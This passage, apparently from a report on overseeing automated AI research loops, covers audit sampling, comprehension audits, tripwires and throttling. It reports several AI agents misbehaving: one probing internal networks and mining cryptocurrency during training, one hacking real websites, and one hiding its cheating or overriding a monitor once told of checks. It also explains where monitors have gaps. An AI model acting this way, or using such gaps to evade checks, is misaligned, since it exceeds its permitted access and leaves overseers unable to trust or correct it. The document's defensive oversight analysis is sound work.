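Risk-directed selection means reviewing the changes that look most likely to be faulty, such as those with an unusually large jump in the score or an approval that took ten seconds. It is by far the fastest method in this section for finding faults. If these signs pick out changes with a fault rate of 10% instead of 2%, the team needs 32 reviews instead of 164 and can finish in under two days.

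But some audits must stay random. The team can't use a risk-directed sample to estimate how many faults the other changes contain, because it chose the sampled changes for being unusual. Warning signs are also based on past faults, so a new kind of fault may not trigger any of them. If reviewers audit only changes that show warning signs, they will keep concluding that the signs work.

Reviewing a random sample takes time. If the team gives six of its ten spare daily reviews to suspicious changes and four to random ones, the 164 random reviews take 41 working days. That is too slow to serve as an alarm, but it still gives the team a fair estimate of the fault rate every two months and a way to check whether the warning signs are missing faults.

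### Where sampling fails

Sampling is a poor defence against a single catastrophic fault. Suppose one of 400 changes copies the held-out test set into the training data. Reviewers who read half the changes and spot 70% of the faults in what they read have a 35% chance of catching it. Reading every change raises the chance only to 70%. A second, independent reading would raise it to 91%, but two people on the same team often share blind spots. A change that could do this much damage needs a separate check that blocks it until it passes.

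Faults that cluster are harder to find if the sample clusters too. Suppose a model writes 10,000 training problems in 50 batches, using a different prompt for each batch, and one bad prompt spoils its entire batch. The fault rate is 2%, as before. If reviewers read 164 problems chosen at random from all 50 batches, the formula still gives a 90% chance of finding a fault. If they save time by reading 41 problems in each of four batches, they have only an 8% chance of including the bad batch.

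The 90% may be too optimistic even for the well-spread sample. All the spoiled problems share one fault, so a reviewer who fails to recognise it once will probably fail every time. If there is a 70% chance that the reviewers can recognise the fault at all, their chance of finding it drops to about 67%, and reading more problems can't raise it above 70%. Clustering does make the follow-up easier, because a reviewer who finds one spoiled problem can then check the rest of its batch.

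Reviewers can't detect some faults by looking at items one at a time. They can't tell from one document that a rare topic has vanished from the data, and they can't tell that a score was lucky without seeing the log of failed attempts. For these faults *s* is zero, so the formula divides by zero and no number of reviews is enough. The team has to compare large samples from different rounds instead. The fall in *R-Zero*'s label accuracy was clear from 200 labels per round, but nobody could have distinguished it from chance with only 20.

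What a reviewer opens can also affect whether they see a fault. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe an example from their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The laboratory was testing how well AI agents do routine research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group.

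The agent's figures fell within the permitted range, so it passed. When the researchers looked at how it had worked, they found that it had used data from one fly, whose speed happened to be close to the average, to represent the whole group. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". An auditor who checked only the figures would have approved a thousand outputs like this one.

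Reading the process takes much longer than reading the result. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to produce two city names. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer would need about half an hour to read the messages.

Larger cases are far too long for a person to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR's small team had AI do much of the analysis, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and was unsure whether it could trust the results. When a single item is this large, the auditor also has to sample within it, which raises all the same problems.

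### Keeping reviewers able to find faults

The formula treats *s* as fixed, but a reviewer's ability to spot faults can change, and good automation may reduce it. Bainbridge (1983) argued this in *Ironies of Automation* about people who supervised automated industrial plants. An operator who only watches a process stops practising the skills needed to run it. When the automation then fails in some unusual way, the operator needs more skill than normal operation required but has less than before.

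Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of an automated plant rely on what they learned from running it by hand, and that the next generation won't have that experience. Today's reviewers of AI-written training code mostly learned by writing such code themselves, but their successors may not.

Attention fades much faster than skill. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where little happened. Requiring them to keep a log didn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour limit may not apply exactly to code reviewers, since reading code is more engaging than watching a dial, but a reviewer who has approved 50 sound changes in a row is in a similar position.

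People who supervise AI agents can develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. They can also develop approval fatigue, when an agent asks for permission so often that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues review the research on both and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite work in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

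Passi and Singh make the related point that a very reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. In the earlier table, if a loop's fault rate falls from 2% to 0.5% and its reviewers go from spotting 70% of faults to 40%, the number of reviews needed rises from 164 to 1,151. At 20 reviews a day, that would take nearly 12 working weeks.

The best experimental evidence on skill comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The study gave 52 programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience, two tasks using a Python library that none of them knew. A random half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

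Anthropic reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test the skill a reviewer most needs. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

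How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Four participants who had it write all their code averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so stronger learners may have been more likely to ask conceptual questions.

The experiment measured how well people learned something new in about an hour, not whether experienced reviewers lose skills they already have. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale, because controlled studies are too small and usage data from deployed systems doesn't record what people learn. Mitchell and colleagues' paper argues from other people's studies, some of which are self-reports. It is reasonable to expect reviewers' skills to fade, but nobody has measured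 how quickly they fade in an AI company.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts and the user has to keep up with a plan already under way. Keeping up is less of a problem in a sampling audit, because the reviewer examines finished work and can take as long as necessary.

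Several of their remedies would suit an audit team:

- Reviewers record their own verdict before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it can't sway them.
- They regularly do some of the underlying work without AI, to keep their skills.
- They rotate between tasks and take compulsory breaks.
- Nobody reviews work that they would benefit from approving.
- The team tracks whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same.
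- The team plants known errors, and a missed one leads to a break, a change of task or retraining.

They acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to game the measurements. A reviewer can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it, but it is harder to catch planted errors without doing the review. Bainbridge warned against making an automated system fail more often just to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. Planting errors only in the review queue avoids most of this problem, since the loop itself works as usual and a little distrust is useful in a reviewer. But frequent planted errors keep reviewers unusually alert, so the measured *s* is probably higher than the true figure for rare, real faults.

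A loop that trains on its reviewers' approvals carries a further risk. A tired reviewer tends to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues point out that training on those approvals would teach the model to produce more such summaries, which would make the next reviewer's job even harder.

### Comprehension audits

A planted error tests whether a reviewer can find a mistake, but not whether the people who run a loop understand what it has built. To test that understanding directly, Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work, a meeting they compare to a thesis defence. Regulators already examine nuclear plant operators and pilots in person, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme under which an AI company must show that its people understand their work before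 it may continue.

The auditors need the technical expertise of specialists in the field and extended access to the company's code, documents and plans. Ideally they come from outside the company. They follow the research as it happens and choose which contributions to audit, within a fixed budget. They may choose a contribution because it is important or new, seems to have had little human review, or comes from a team that hasn't been audited recently. Some selections should be random, so that the results can reveal trends.

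The auditors prepare without telling the team. If they decide an audit isn't worthwhile, they can write a short screening report instead, unless the audit came from the random draw. Once they notify the team, the meeting must happen soon enough that nobody has time to learn the material from scratch. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the contribution goes on hold until it takes place.

The meeting might last up to ninety minutes. The contributors may use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to produce answers. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way, how it fails and how it changed. They follow up wherever an answer seems to lack detail. If contributors learned something only after the work was finished, they have to say so, because the audit concerns what they understood when they approved it.

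No one person has to know everything, but for each important aspect, at least one contributor must be able to answer. The required depth varies:

| Required understanding | Aspects |
|---|---|
| Thorough | Architecture and design; how the software behaves; the process and reasons for changes |
| Good familiarity | Main findings; analysis of the results |
| No more than the field in general has | What happens inside the model; why it behaves as it does |

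The last row applies even if nobody fully understands a neural network. A researcher has to explain what data went into a model's training and how the team measured the result, but not why the model learned to flatter its users.

Auditors give one of three grades. A pass means that the team showed acceptable understanding of everything the auditors examined. A conditional pass means that there was a gap in a less critical area, or one caused by someone's recent departure, and it comes with a deadline for closing the gap. A team fails if there is even one important thing that nobody could explain, or if understanding was poor throughout an important part of the work.

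Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the line between passing and failing with two invented cases. In the first, a team has built a harness that scores training runs and automatically promotes the best checkpoint. The lead explains the design well and says the harness excludes runs that stop early. When an auditor asks to see where this happens, a contributor opens the code and finds that the harness instead fills in an unfinished run's missing scores with the median of the others. Nobody knows whether it has ever promoted such a run. The team fails, even though people had reviewed every pull request and all the tests had passed.

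In the second case, an engineer reran a set of benchmarks after one score shifted by six points, and reported the second result. The engineer can list three possible causes and explain why the team chose not to investigate, and admits under questioning that there was no good reason to discard the first run. The team passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because the audit tests understanding and the engineer understood the work, including its weak point. A company would therefore still need other checks on whether its results are right.

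### What happens after a failure

When a contribution fails an audit, its team stops developing it, and the company pauses internal use and public release of every system that depends on it. Pausing internal use matters because a training loop may use a model long before any customer does. An executive becomes responsible for fixing the problem by a deadline. The pause ends when the auditors confirm that the team now understands the work.

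After repeated failures, or a failure in a critical system, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Audit results must not affect anyone's performance review, since people who fear for their jobs would have more reason to bluff.

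When an expert leaves, the people who build on that expert's work have to show that they understand it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest two months as a reasonable limit for important systems. Without such a rule, a company could pass every audit of its new work while nobody understood the older code that work depends on.

### How many audits

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen audits a company would need to find at least one failure.

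| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These numbers match the sampling formula with *s* equal to 1, so they assume that an audit never passes a team that should fail. If auditors recognised only 70% of such teams, 22 audits at a failure rate of 10% would have about an 80% chance, instead of 90%, of finding one. Reaching 90% would take 32 audits.

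Bodkin and colleagues designed the method to detect a widespread loss of understanding, and it suits that purpose. If one team in four at a company had lost track of its own work, 17 audits in a quarter would almost certainly reveal the problem. If only one team in a hundred had, the company would need about 230 audits for a 90% chance of finding it, and the auditors would have to rely on warning signs.

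The proposed pilot would run at least 22 audits at one leading AI company. Two outside auditors, who would have no power to stop anything, would spend about two weeks learning how the company works, then carry out roughly two audits a week for about three months. This would take around 1,000 hours of the auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit. The company's staff would spend about 150 hours, mostly in ninety-minute meetings of four people. These totals exclude the time spent training the auditors and arranging their access.

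For a company with thousands of employees, 150 hours is very little. The constraint is the auditors' time, since few people outside the leading companies could question those companies' researchers as equals.

The pilot is mainly meant to test whether the method works reliably. The two auditors would grade each team separately before comparing notes, and should agree on at least 90% of the ratings. But if almost every team passes, two lenient auditors could reach 90% by passing everyone. Bodkin and colleagues also concede that if the pilot finds no gaps, it can't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits missed them. One way to find out would be to have the auditors unknowingly question a few people who had no part in the work. If those people pass, the audit is too easy.

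### Objections to comprehension audits

The most obvious objection is that people will cram. Bodkin and colleagues use short notice, secret preparation and unscripted follow-up questions to make cramming difficult, and promise no personal consequences to make it less tempting. The auditors also check the records for signs that the team understood the work when it approved it. These measures probably won't stop all cramming, because an AI assistant can explain a codebase to its nominal owner in an afternoon. But someone who crams successfully still learns how the work functions, which is better than never understanding it.

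Contributors might also get answers from an AI during the meeting. Shen and Tamkin's trial suggests that this is a serious concern: in their first pilot study, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. Those participants were working online and unobserved, though, and a live conversation is much easier to police. The auditors may fail a team if they see signs of cheating.

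Another objection is that the auditors may not be independent. Internal auditors could come under pressure to approve a release, and external ones may depend on the company for income or access. Bodkin and colleagues propose rules against conflicts of interest, a board to oversee the auditors and, as the strongest protection, compulsory audits by a firm that the company doesn't choose. They accept that the current market is weak. There are only a few leading AI companies, and the organisations that evaluate them mostly depend on their voluntary cooperation.

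OpenAI's recent experience supports this concern. In November 2026 it began hosting outside assessors from four organisations, after its chief executive promised them "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise.

Audits could also become superficial if auditors lack the expertise, access or time to notice a weak answer. Bodkin and colleagues answer that the auditors would be experts who stay for months, read the code in advance and rotate between teams. The invented harness case shows why this matters, since the lead's first answers were good and only a request to see the code exposed the gap. Only a trial can show whether real auditors would make that request.

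No AI company had reported a trial of comprehension audits by early December 2026, and Bodkin and colleagues list the lack of real-world experience as a limitation. The assessments now under way at OpenAI have a different purpose. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes them as independent evaluations of model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four months of work by six people on whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests.

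GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that these assessments become continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It proposes starting with the monitoring of internal agents, their permissions and security controls, and model alignment. Assessors with that much access to a company's systems, documents and staff would already have most of what a comprehension audit needs, so adding a few ninety-minute interviews would take little extra work.

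## Setting tripwires that stop the loop

A tripwire is a preset condition that automatically stops or slows the loop. It can react within minutes, whereas a sampling audit can take days to find a fault while the loop keeps building on it. To set a tripwire, a team chooses a signal to measure, a threshold for that signal, and a response to crossing it. The team should settle all three before the run starts, because people excited by a new score easily find reasons to dismiss an alarm.

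### Signals inside a run

| Signal | Possible fault | Innocent explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training score rises but held-out score doesn't | The model is learning quirks of the grader or the training problems | Chance | Hold the checkpoint |
| Score jumps suddenly | Leaked test questions or a faked score | A real discovery | Hold the change until a person has read it |
| Outputs become less varied | One answer to everything | The model has learned the right answers | Pause training and read samples |
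| Grader's code changes | Tampering | An approved edit that nobody registered | Stop the loop |
| Unexpected network or processor use | An agent acting outside its task | A wrong setting | Cut network access and stop the loop |

Some gap between the training score and the held-out score is normal, so the threshold has to allow for chance. If a model gets 75% of 400 held-out questions right, chance moves that score by a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. An alarm set one standard deviation below the expected score would go off by chance in about one check in six. At three standard deviations, or 6.5 points, that falls to about one in 740. If the held-out questions have leaked into the training data, the gap won't widen, because both scores rise together. An alarm for sudden jumps has a better chance of catching that.

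A loop's past improvements are a reasonable guide to what counts as an unusual jump. The 20 improvements from Karpathy's two-day run made training 11% faster in total, or about half a percent each. A team running a similar loop might hold for review any single change that appears to gain 3% or more. Real breakthroughs will also trigger this alarm, so the team should read the change rather than automatically discard it.

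Variety is harder to monitor, because a model that is learning maths should agree with itself more often. If it gives the same answer to one problem sixteen times, it may have solved the problem. But it should still give different answers to different problems. The self-trained model that Shafayat and colleagues studied ended up giving the same answer to every problem. Counting distinct answers within each problem would have made this look like progress, but counting them across 1,000 problems would have exposed the failure.

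Unapproved edits to the grader are the easiest signal to set a threshold for, since there should be none. Before every run, a program can compute a hash of each grader file (a short code that changes if any character in the file does) and compare it with the approved value. In autoresearch, where only a written rule protects the evaluation file, this would take a few lines of code. But an agent can leave the grader alone and overwrite the score afterwards, so the check has to include every file that handles the score and run somewhere the agent can't edit.

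### The ROME security alerts

Network and processor use can reveal behaviour that would not show up in any score. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that during the training of ROME, a model that works as a software agent, the cloud provider's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach parts of the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

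The team first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder. The violations then recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the violations occurred during episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had started this activity itself, although its tasks neither included nor required it.

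The training curves showed no sign of the extra activity, presumably because the score measured success at the tasks and the activity didn't affect it much. The firewall, which the agent couldn't control, did raise alerts, but no response had been fixed in advance. The researchers connected the alerts with their own agent only after several recurrences. A rule suspending any run that makes an unexplained outside connection would have suspended the run at the first alert.

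The team later built examples of similar temptations and trained the model on safe ways to handle them. That may make such behaviour rarer, but it also makes the alarm more important, because people are less likely to look for a problem they think they have fixed.

### Slow drift

A threshold on a single day's reading is poor at detecting slow decline, because each day looks only slightly worse than normal. A cumulative-sum chart, which factories have used since the 1950s, adds up the small shortfalls. Let $\mu$ be the normal value, $x_t$ today's reading, and *k* an allowance for ordinary variation. The running total is

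$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + \mu - x_t - k)$$

and the alarm goes off when it exceeds a limit *h*. Good days reduce the total, but never below zero, so a long good spell can't build up credit that hides a later decline.

Suppose a team checks 200 labels a day against an outside answer key, and 80% are normally right. The daily figure varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The team sets *k* at 1.5 and *h* at 15. Then a change to the data recipe lowers the true accuracy to 77%.

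| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels right (%) | 79 | 76 | 78 | 75 | 79 | 76 | 77 | 75 | 78 | 76 |
| Running total | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 6 | 8.5 | 10 | 13.5 | 14 | 16.5 |

On day two, for example, the shortfall is 4 points, and subtracting the allowance leaves 2.5. The alarm goes off on day ten, although no single reading was below 75%. An ordinary alarm set three standard deviations below normal, at 71%, would not have gone off.

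If the readings are independent and follow a bell curve, the chart takes about ten days on average to detect a fall of this size, while the ordinary alarm takes about 44. Both give a false alarm only once every two years or more. In ten days the loop in the running example can still accept 400 changes, so the chart suits gradual damage and doesn't replace the faster alarms. The ordinary alarm is enough for a steep fall, and would have caught *R-Zero*'s drop from 79% to 69% in a single round.

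The team should keep the normal value fixed until someone has established why the readings moved. If the team recalculates it each week from recent readings, 77% soon becomes normal and the total stops growing.

### How many alarms a team can afford

The running example's loop makes 400 runs a day. Suppose 2 of them are bad, and an alarm catches 80% of bad runs and wrongly flags 3% of good ones. On an average day it catches 1.6 bad runs and flags 398 × 0.03 ≈ 11.9 good ones. That is about 13.5 alarms, of which only 12% are right. Most alarms are false even at a 3% error rate because there are 199 good runs for every bad one.

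If each alarm takes one review, the alarms use about two thirds of the team's 20 daily reviews. A team that has reserved ten reviews for high-risk changes can't investigate them all. A stricter setting makes the workload manageable, but misses more:

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs caught | 80% | 60% |
| Good runs wrongly flagged | 3% | 0.5% |
| Alarms a day | 13.5 | 3.2 |
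| Alarms that are right | 12% | 38% |
| Share of review capacity used | 68% | 16% |
| Bad runs missed a day | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The looser setting requires about ten extra reviews a day and catches 0.4 more bad runs a day, or one for every 26 extra reviews. That isn't obviously wasteful, since reviewers reading a random sample where 2% of changes are faulty would have to read about 50 to find one. A team with spare reviewers might reasonably choose the looser setting, but this team has no spare reviewers.

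It could instead apply the alarm only to the 40 changes that the loop accepts. Cheating tends to raise the score, so suppose that both bad runs are among them. The looser setting then wrongly flags about one of the 38 good changes. It raises 2.7 alarms a day in total, and 58% of them are correct. This works for faults that do harm only when the loop builds on them. Security alarms have to cover all 400 runs, because an agent that breaks into another system has done damage even if the loop discards the run.

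If every alarm stopped the whole loop for two hours while someone investigated, the looser setting would keep the loop idle about 53% of the time, and the stricter one about 21%. When an alarm is usually wrong, it makes more sense to hold only the suspicious run and any that depend on it, and let the others continue. Stopping the whole loop suits alarms that are rare and serious, such as one for an unapproved edit to the grader.

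Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents involves the same trade-off. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment of the dangers of its models, Claude models read the records of agents' work and flag anything that looks like deception, sabotage or an attempt to avoid being watched. A second automated stage filters out common false alarms and summarises the rest, and people then examine about 50 records a week.

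The second stage cut false alarms roughly 185-fold, but in two cases it also removed most of the true ones. If a filter cut the looser alarm's false alarms by the same factor and kept half of its true ones, the team in the running example would get less than one alarm a day, and more than 90% would be right. The team would also miss 60% of the bad runs, but the filter would seem excellent to the reviewers because they see only the alarms that get through.

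One of Anthropic's monitors reads only a quarter of the coding-agent records in which an action might have a serious effect. That may be enough to catch repeated misbehaviour. If the monitor samples records at random, it has about a 94% chance of reading at least one of ten bad actions. It has only a 25% chance of reading a bad action that happens once, and it might not recognise the action even then.

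### Making sure that an alarm leads to action

The stop should be automatic because nobody may be awake at 3 a.m. to make the decision, and a loop that makes 400 runs a day finishes about 130 in eight hours. A program outside the loop should suspend the work and preserve the logs. A named person who doesn't benefit from the loop running on time should then decide whether to restart it and record the reason in writing.

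The team also needs a rule for when the monitor is silent, because a broken monitor looks the same as one with nothing to report. The monitor can send a signal every few minutes to confirm that it is working, and the loop can stop if the signal doesn't arrive. The team should plant a fault from time to time to test the whole chain, from the measurement to the person who receives the alert.

Keeping records doesn't help if nothing acts on them. Mowshowitz points to an Anthropic evaluation in which a model had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. Anthropic didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records. A tripwire with a threshold of zero outside connections could have stopped the evaluation at the first one.

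### How signals weaken

Many alarms for AI agents rely on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. This reasoning can reveal an intention to cheat that isn't visible in the finished work. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the reasoning did better in practical settings than monitors that see only the actions, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. But the reasoning may become less useful for monitoring if developers change their training methods, training data or model size. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers from several competing AI companies, gives a similar warning and recommends using chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other safety methods.

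The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has studied how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. The study, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), drew on expert interviews.

A model may behave better when it detects signs of a test. Good behaviour in the test is then weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary work, so a team that bases its thresholds on test results may set them wrongly. Anthropic argues in its August report that this only partly undermines its alignment tests, while Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them quite a bit.

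In an Anthropic experiment that Mowshowitz describes, researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward. When they presented a set of impossible coding problems as a test for reward hacking, the model cheated much less and often reasoned that not cheating was the desired behaviour. When they told it that they would check for reward hacking, it often tried to hide its cheating or override the monitor. The researchers deliberately made this model prone to cheating, so the experiment doesn't show how common such behaviour is, but it does show that announcing a monitor can change the signal it produces.

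Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring has gaps that a sufficiently aware model could predict, and that there are simple ways to turn the monitoring off. When the company asked its models, including Mythos 5, to guess the most important weaknesses, none mentioned these. This is mildly reassuring, although a model that wanted to exploit a weakness would have a reason to leave it out. Mowshowitz would close the gaps by giving every output, however harmless it looks, a small random chance of being checked.

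A loop can weaken its alarm even if no model tries to evade it. If a team discards every flagged run and trains on the rest, the only bad runs left are those the alarm can't detect, and each new model learns from them. Mowshowitz similarly argues that if monitoring results influence training, training rewards models for hiding their reasoning. The commentary lists cases from the August report's disclosures in which Anthropic's training had put grading pressure on the chain of thought.

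The number of alarms is a poor guide to whether this is happening. If the looser alarm's catch rate fell from 80% to 40%, it would go off 12.7 times a day instead of 13.5, because most of its alarms are false. Nobody would notice that drop amid normal daily variation. Planted faults measure the catch rate directly if the model can't tell them from real work. Firewall alerts and file hashes also help because they don't depend on what a model writes about itself.

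### A tripwire for a whole company

A company can also set a tripwire for the pace of its research as a whole. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, contains a threshold for automated research and development. The company crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. For the acceleration to count, three things must hold:

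- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and twice as fast as the fastest pace it sustained over at least three model generations without them.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- Continuing the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

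Doubling the pace means fitting two years' progress into one. In the policy's example, computing power triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain in one year is 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

In its August report, Anthropic calls this doubling a potential early warning, not evidence that the danger has arrived. According to Mowshowitz's commentary, the most acute danger it has in mind is a thousandfold to ten-billion-fold gain within one year. A threshold far below that is sensible because a company needs time to respond. METR had criticised the February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

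For the replacement test, Anthropic has a fairly clear signal. It measures how often a model identifies the underlying cause of problems that its staff have already solved. The company thinks a model that scores about 85% could replace its research staff. Its best internal model in the August report, Model 2, scored 62.8%, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

The acceleration test is much harder to apply. Anthropic said publicly in August that it had not reached a doubling, but SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator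 implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but disagreed about the warning, which METR thought the models had plausibly already triggered. Cotra goes further and reads METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic stated in its November 2026 filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

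Part of the disagreement may come from the baseline. Brinsa notes that the earlier period in METR's comparison included a relatively slow stretch, which could make the later increase look larger. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the fastest pace sustained without much help from AI, so progress could be twice as fast by METR's measure but less than twice as fast by Anthropic's.

METR's range of plausible figures also extends well to either side of two, so whether the tripwire has been triggered depends on the burden of proof. It has been triggered if the company must respond unless it can show that progress is below twice the old pace, but not if the company need respond only once someone shows that progress is above that level. The first rule makes more sense for an early warning, because waiting for proof delays the response. Slow reporting delays it too. METR's verdict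 on the July models came out on November 5, just over sixteen weeks after the date it concerned.

### What makes a threshold binding

A program can enforce a tripwire in a training loop by canceling the job, but a company's threshold is binding only if people do what they said they would. Anthropic's original policy went a long way toward a binding threshold. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

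Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument, and it leads some people to favour industry-wide limits. But dropping the pledge also removed the tripwire's requirement to stop.

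Under the current policy, crossing the threshold doesn't automatically stop development. The policy lists measures that Anthropic plans to have in place by then, including ambitious security projects, central logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for problems, and regular tests of its models' alignment. Mowshowitz thinks the company is not close to completing them all.

Anthropic does promise to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a model beyond the threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risks are contained, and its own protections fall short of theirs. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing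 in other cases. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company decided not to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly.

The verdict on the threshold matters because both promises to delay apply only to models that cross it, as does the requirement for an outside review when a risk report leaves out important information. Anthropic itself makes the measurement, and its chief executive and responsible scaling officer make the final decision. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review even below the threshold, but according to Mowshowitz it hadn't done so for the August report. Outside review can catch simple mistakes as well as disputed judgements. For example, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one in its February report.

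A threshold is also weaker if the company can rewrite it when it is close to being met. Anthropic revised this one in April 2026 and again on July 8, a week before the date the August report covers. The July revision clarified that a constant or slowing pace of progress wouldn't meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic explains that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which it concedes has been difficult to define. Mowshowitz finds the new wording harder to follow but acceptable.

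Mowshowitz objects more broadly that when a company crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, it will probably adjust the threshold, which defeats the purpose of fixing it in advance. He wants a much higher bar for changing the rules, especially when an alarm is pending, but he would still allow them to be loosened, since otherwise nobody could risk making them strict. Anthropic's board has to approve each change in consultation with the Trust, and the company publishes a record of changes, but a new version can take effect on the day it is published. A six-month waiting period would prevent the company from loosening a threshold just as its models reached it.

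## Slowing the loop to the speed of review

Throttling means limiting how fast a loop runs, or how much it may change, before the next review. Unlike a tripwire, which acts only when a signal looks wrong, a throttle slows the loop even when everything looks normal. Throttling therefore delays progress more, but it limits how much the loop can build on a fault that no alarm detects.

### Ways to throttle a loop

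A team can cap the number of accepted changes waiting for review. When the backlog reaches the cap, the loop can't accept another change until a reviewer finishes one. Suppose the team in the running example tries to review everything and sets the cap at 40. The loop accepts 40 changes a day and the reviewers clear 20, so the backlog reaches the cap after two days. From then on the loop accepts only 20 a day, and each change waits 40 ÷ 20 = 2 days. A cap of 20 would halve the wait without slowing the loop any further, as long as the reviewers never run out of work.

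While the loop is at the cap, it can keep running experiments and hold the promising ones as candidates. This keeps the processors busy, but the code changes while the candidates wait, so the loop has to test them again before accepting them. A cap also gives reviewers a reason to hurry, because each approval lets the loop move on.

With a compute allowance, the team gives the loop enough processor time for, say, 400 experiments, and a reviewer who is satisfied with the results grants time for the next 400. If no reviewer is available, the loop stops when the allowance runs out. The allowance also limits what an agent can do if it misuses the processors. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) includes compute limits on experiments among its safeguards.

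But processor time is a poor measure of change, since a single experiment that uses little of it can rewrite the data filter. If training methods become three times as efficient over a year, the same allowance also allows three times as much training by the end of the year. The team therefore has to keep reducing the allowance or combine it with a cap on changes.

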